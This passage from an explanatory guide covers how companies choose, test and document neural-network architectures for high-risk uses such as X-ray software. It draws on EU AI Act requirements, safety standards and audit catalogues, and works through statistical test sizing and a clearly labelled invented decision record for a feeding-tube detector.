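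ECMWF has since continued to introduce newer systems in stages. In November, its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) announced real-time runs of a design that works directly from observations, without the physics-based model's estimate. The six-week forecasts in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which ECMWF announced in December, are still experimental.

### When a company still has to wait

Staged use works best when people notice failures quickly and can undo the harm. If a fault in an implant causes permanent injury, a first stage of 20 patients is far better than one of 2,000, but withdrawing the product won't help those 20. If such injuries typically take three years to appear, the company has to wait at least that long between the first stage and the second, and it gathers evidence during the wait by following the first group.

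A system without a fallback is also a poor candidate for a new design. The ECSS handbook excludes the most critical category of space software, which includes software whose failure could kill someone or destroy the whole system when nothing else can compensate. A company in this position should delay until it has built a fallback or has much stronger evidence, such as a proof of the properties that matter, even if the design was published at least two years ago.

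Some failures go unnoticed for years. Suppose the X-ray company also wants its network to judge which small spots on the lung are harmless. If the network labels an early cancer harmless, nobody may know for five years, so good results from six months of shadow running would be very weak evidence that it avoids this mistake. The company can avoid part of the wait by running the network on X-rays from five or more years ago, since the hospital already knows what happened to those patients.

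Old records have limits, however. Scanners may have changed, and patients who moved away may be missing from the follow-up. The records also show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. If doctors operated on a patient whom the network would have sent home, nobody can tell from the records whether going home would have been safe. To test such decisions, the company needs a carefully monitored trial that lasts long enough for any harm to appear.

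## Writing and auditing the reasons for the choice

After a company has tested the candidate architectures and planned a rollout, it still has to explain its choice to people who weren't involved, such as a regulator, a hospital's lawyers or the engineers who take over the system five years later. EU law will require a written explanation for many high-risk systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

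The EU AI Act sets no minimum age for an architecture. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for systems the Act classifies as "high-risk", and Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces them as amended in July 2026. They apply to the finished system, so a provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) could comply with a four-month-old design, and using a twenty-year-old design would not guarantee compliance.

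Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. A new design has few known faults, but faults found in related designs are foreseeable. For example, a company that used a new kind of vision transformer in 2026 could hardly claim that artefact tokens were unforeseeable.

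Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. The provider can make the system robust through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the system's general logic, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, any trade-offs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider could give the architecture being more than two years old as one reason for choosing it, but that would not supply most of the required information.

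These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The second date would normally apply to X-ray software, which is a medical device.

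The transition does favour older products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Suppose the X-ray company launches its convolutional network in 2027 and its newer network in September 2028. Only the newer one would have to comply from the start. The exemption depends on when the product went on sale, not on how old its architecture is, and it is no reason to think the older product is safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

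Once the rules apply, a "substantial modification" can trigger a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company that expects to retrain its network every year should therefore describe the retraining, and its limits, in the original documents.

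### Whether "state of the art" means old or new

Article 8 requires providers to take into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act does not define. The European Commission's *Article 8*, a summary without legal force, paraphrases it as "the latest developments in AI technology", which seems to favour recent methods. But "generally acknowledged" favours established ones, since few people have heard of a design that is four months old. Under ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, the state of the art is generally accepted good practice and need not be the most advanced technology available.

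Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as applying measures that reflect the state of the art. On that reading, "state of the art" mainly concerns how well the provider deals with risk. An older convolutional network can meet the standard if the provider tests for small shifts and uses current training methods, as can a new design evaluated by accepted methods. Age would matter in extreme cases. A company that built X-ray software on AlexNet in 2026 would have trouble explaining why it ignored well-known, more accurate designs. Courts have not settled the question, because the obligations are not yet in force.

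### Standards and audit catalogues

Until the EU's own standards arrive, companies can use several other documents, none of which sets a minimum age.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. In class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards in full. In class II they cannot, but they can use other methods to show that the system has the necessary properties. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. A small new network that verification tools can handle may therefore be easier to justify than a large language model built on a nine-year-old design. ISO/PAS 8800, published the same year for road vehicles, requires an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk from an AI component is acceptable. It covers the choice of AI technology along with data, testing and monitoring on the road.

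AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detail on how to record the choice. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers use it to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developers log every decision about the model and the reasons for it. In the worked example, a road-sign detector, they choose the YOLO design because others have used it successfully for driving, and they log its known problems as well as its benefits.

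That precedent only makes YOLO a candidate. The trained network still has to pass the developers' tests and then a separate verification with data they have not used. If they combine techniques in a new way, they must show that the combination works as well as expected, even if each technique is old. AMLAS is mainly for conventional networks such as image classifiers, so it would suit the X-ray company's detector better than a language model that drafts reports.

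TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, has its own audit catalogue. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) published the first version, which covered only low-risk uses, in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. It required developers to use "scientifically established methods" and to show that they could not solve the task well enough without machine learning. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which requires developers to select an architecture using established methods and to give clear reasons for their design decisions. Developers can still choose a new architecture if their selection process is sound. Schweighofer and colleagues expect newer designs, such as state-space models, to become prominent for long answers.

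The core of the catalogue has three parts:

- a precise description of where and on what inputs the system will work, including how to draw a random sample of those inputs
- minimum performance requirements based on the risks
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples.

The sampling method can change the meaning of a score. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a scratch detector for painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a random sample, the detector could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Similarly, an X-ray network could score well overall despite poor results for children.

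AMLAS and the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue also call for different test data. Paterson and colleagues want verification data with extra hard cases, such as obscured signs in fog, while Schweighofer and colleagues want a sample that represents normal use. A company needs both, because hard cases are better at exposing faults but cannot show how often the system will fail in normal use.

A TÜV AUSTRIA certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act, and the full instructions for auditors in TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue are confidential. The Fraunhofer institute's AI Assessment Catalogue is public. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used it to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from a 2018 art installation and used a small convolutional network with 15,640 weights, so a two-year rule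 would have allowed it. It still failed the assessment because it lacked complete documentation and robustness tests, and nobody had properly analysed whether it was biased. The gaps in the documents were hard to fill because the developers had moved on. Autischer and colleagues examined only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six areas, and still found the process slow and cumbersome.

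### How many test cases are enough

Schweighofer and colleagues show why an auditor should look at the size of a test as well as the score. Suppose a system must be right at least 90% of the time, and it gets 94% of the test cases right. The auditor first assumes that its true accuracy is only 90%, then calculates how often luck would produce a result at least this good:

p = Σₖ C(n, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from x to n

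Here n is the number of test cases, x is the number the system got right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. By convention, the system passes if p is below 0.05.

| Test cases | Correct | p | True accuracy is probably at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 (94%) | 0.117 | 88.5% | Fails |
| 200 | 188 (94%) | 0.032 | 90.4% | Passes |

With 100 cases, a system that was right only 90% of the time would do this well in almost 12% of tests, so the evidence is too weak for the system to pass. It would have needed 96 correct answers. Failing the test doesn't prove that its accuracy is below 90%.

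Good systems can also fail a small test. One with a true accuracy of 94% would pass only 28% of the time with 100 cases, 58% with 200, and about 87% with 400. A company should do this calculation before collecting test data, or it may reject a good design because the test was too small.

Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If a company tests ten networks that are each right exactly 90% of the time, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. With two candidates, each would need a p-value below 0.025, and 188 correct answers out of 200 would no longer be enough.

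### A one-page decision record

The main reasons for a choice can fit on one page, with references to the full logs and test reports. Suppose the X-ray company plans a second product, which warns staff when a feeding tube has gone into a patient's lung instead of the stomach. The company requires the software to detect at least 90% of misplaced tubes. It trains two candidate designs, one six years old and one eight months old, each with a recipe suited to that design. It then tests both on the same 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied no training images. All the details in this record are invented.

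| Entry | Older design | Newer design |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture public since | December 2020 | April 2026 |
| Dates of its parts | All layers 2020 or earlier | One layer from April 2026, the rest 2020 or earlier |
| Date of weights | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Known failure modes | Shrinks images early, so it can lose thin lines; sensitive to small shifts | None published; probably sensitive to small shifts |
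| Misplaced tubes missed | 34 of 400 (p = 0.18) | 20 of 400 (p below 0.001) |
| Misses among thin tubes | 20 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Answers changed by a one-pixel shift | 2% | 3% |
| Other people's records | 40 hospitals, but for bone fractures and with other weights | No hospital use; one outside laboratory has reproduced the published results |
| Cost of delay | None | About 47 more missed tubes if the company uses the older design until April 2028 |
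| Safeguards | A doctor checks every X-ray before feeding starts; shadow running, then one hospital | The same |
| What would reverse the decision | A retrained version that meets the 90% requirement and misses no more thin tubes than the newer design | 11 misses among the first 100 misplaced tubes in shadow running, or a newly reported fault that the company can reproduce and cannot fix |
| Decision | Rejected | Accepted for staged use |

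The page should also give the date, the names of the people who decided, the date of the next review and the date the company set the 90% requirement.

The older design found 91.5% of the misplaced tubes but did not pass, because its p of 0.18 is far above the limit of 0.025 for two candidates. The likely cause is the loss of thin lines, a fault that the company had listed before the test. On the 300 thicker tubes, the two designs had 14 misses each.

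The hospitals' experience with the older design is weak evidence here, because they use different weights for a different task. Assuming the company's customers see 1,000 misplaced tubes a year, the newer design would catch 35 more a year than the older one, or about 47 more over the sixteen months until it has been published for two years. Doctors would catch some of those anyway.

A different customer could reverse the decision, even though the designs' ages stay the same. If a hospital used only the thicker tubes, both designs would meet the requirement with equal scores, and the older one would be the better choice because people know more about how it fails.

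The company can write "unknown" for an entry. If it had no information about other users of the newer design, it should say so, since a blank could mean that nobody looked.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should be able to check each entry against something other than the company's word. These questions find most of the gaps:

1. When did the company set its requirements, and when did it first see the results? File histories can show whether a threshold moved after a disappointing test.
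2. Did it try a simpler method? Schweighofer and colleagues often found no explanation of why a project needed a deep neural network at all.
3. Which part of the design does the stated age refer to?
4. Which faults of related designs did the company test for, and on what images?
5. Could the same patient appear in both the training and the test data?
6. How many networks did the company test on the same data, including those that it abandoned?
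7. Did every candidate get a suitable training recipe?
8. For each outside record, were the weights and the task the same, and who checked the outputs?
9. Who can stop the system, and when did staff last practise working without it?
10. What has changed since the company signed the record?

Experienced researchers have got the fifth question wrong. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a 2017 project that trained a network to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers split the images at random, so many patients had X-rays in both the training set and the set used to check the network. The network could score well by recognising features of individual patients. Its performance fell when the researchers later kept each patient's images in the same set.

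The auditor should also repeat at least one result. For the feeding-tube software, the auditor could count the misses in the 400 stored outputs and recalculate p, which takes less than an hour. For the most serious uses, a fresh test is better. The first TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue included a field test on entirely new data and specified that an independent third party should supervise it at higher risk levels.

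### Signs of a weak record

Some statements sound like safety evidence but support a much smaller claim:

| Statement in the record | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Researchers have cited this design 5,000 times" | Many of them never ran it, and some cited it to report a fault |
| "Hundreds of hospitals use it" | They may have different weights, and perhaps none of them has measured the errors |
| "There are no known faults" | This means little unless the record shows who looked and how |
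| "The network is 99% accurate" | If 100 people in 10,000 are ill, a network that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate |
| "Heat maps show that the network looks at the tube" | It can look in the right place and still give the wrong answer |
| "The design is state of the art" | The best score on a public test may not carry over to this hospital's patients |

The 99% example comes from Winter and colleagues, who recommend measuring the share of ill people that the system misses. Citation counts are especially tempting because they are easy to look up and rise with age. An auditor can make them useful by asking the company to search the citing papers for reported faults and list the ones it tested for.

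How a company wrote the record can also reveal a problem. If every entry has the same date, someone probably wrote the reasons after the decision. If the record describes only the winning design, the auditor cannot tell whether there was a real comparison. A condition for reversal such as "if serious concerns emerge" is too vague to act on, because people can always argue that a concern is not yet serious. Schweighofer and colleagues also often found documents without a change history. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether the recorded tests were done on the version that will be used with patients.
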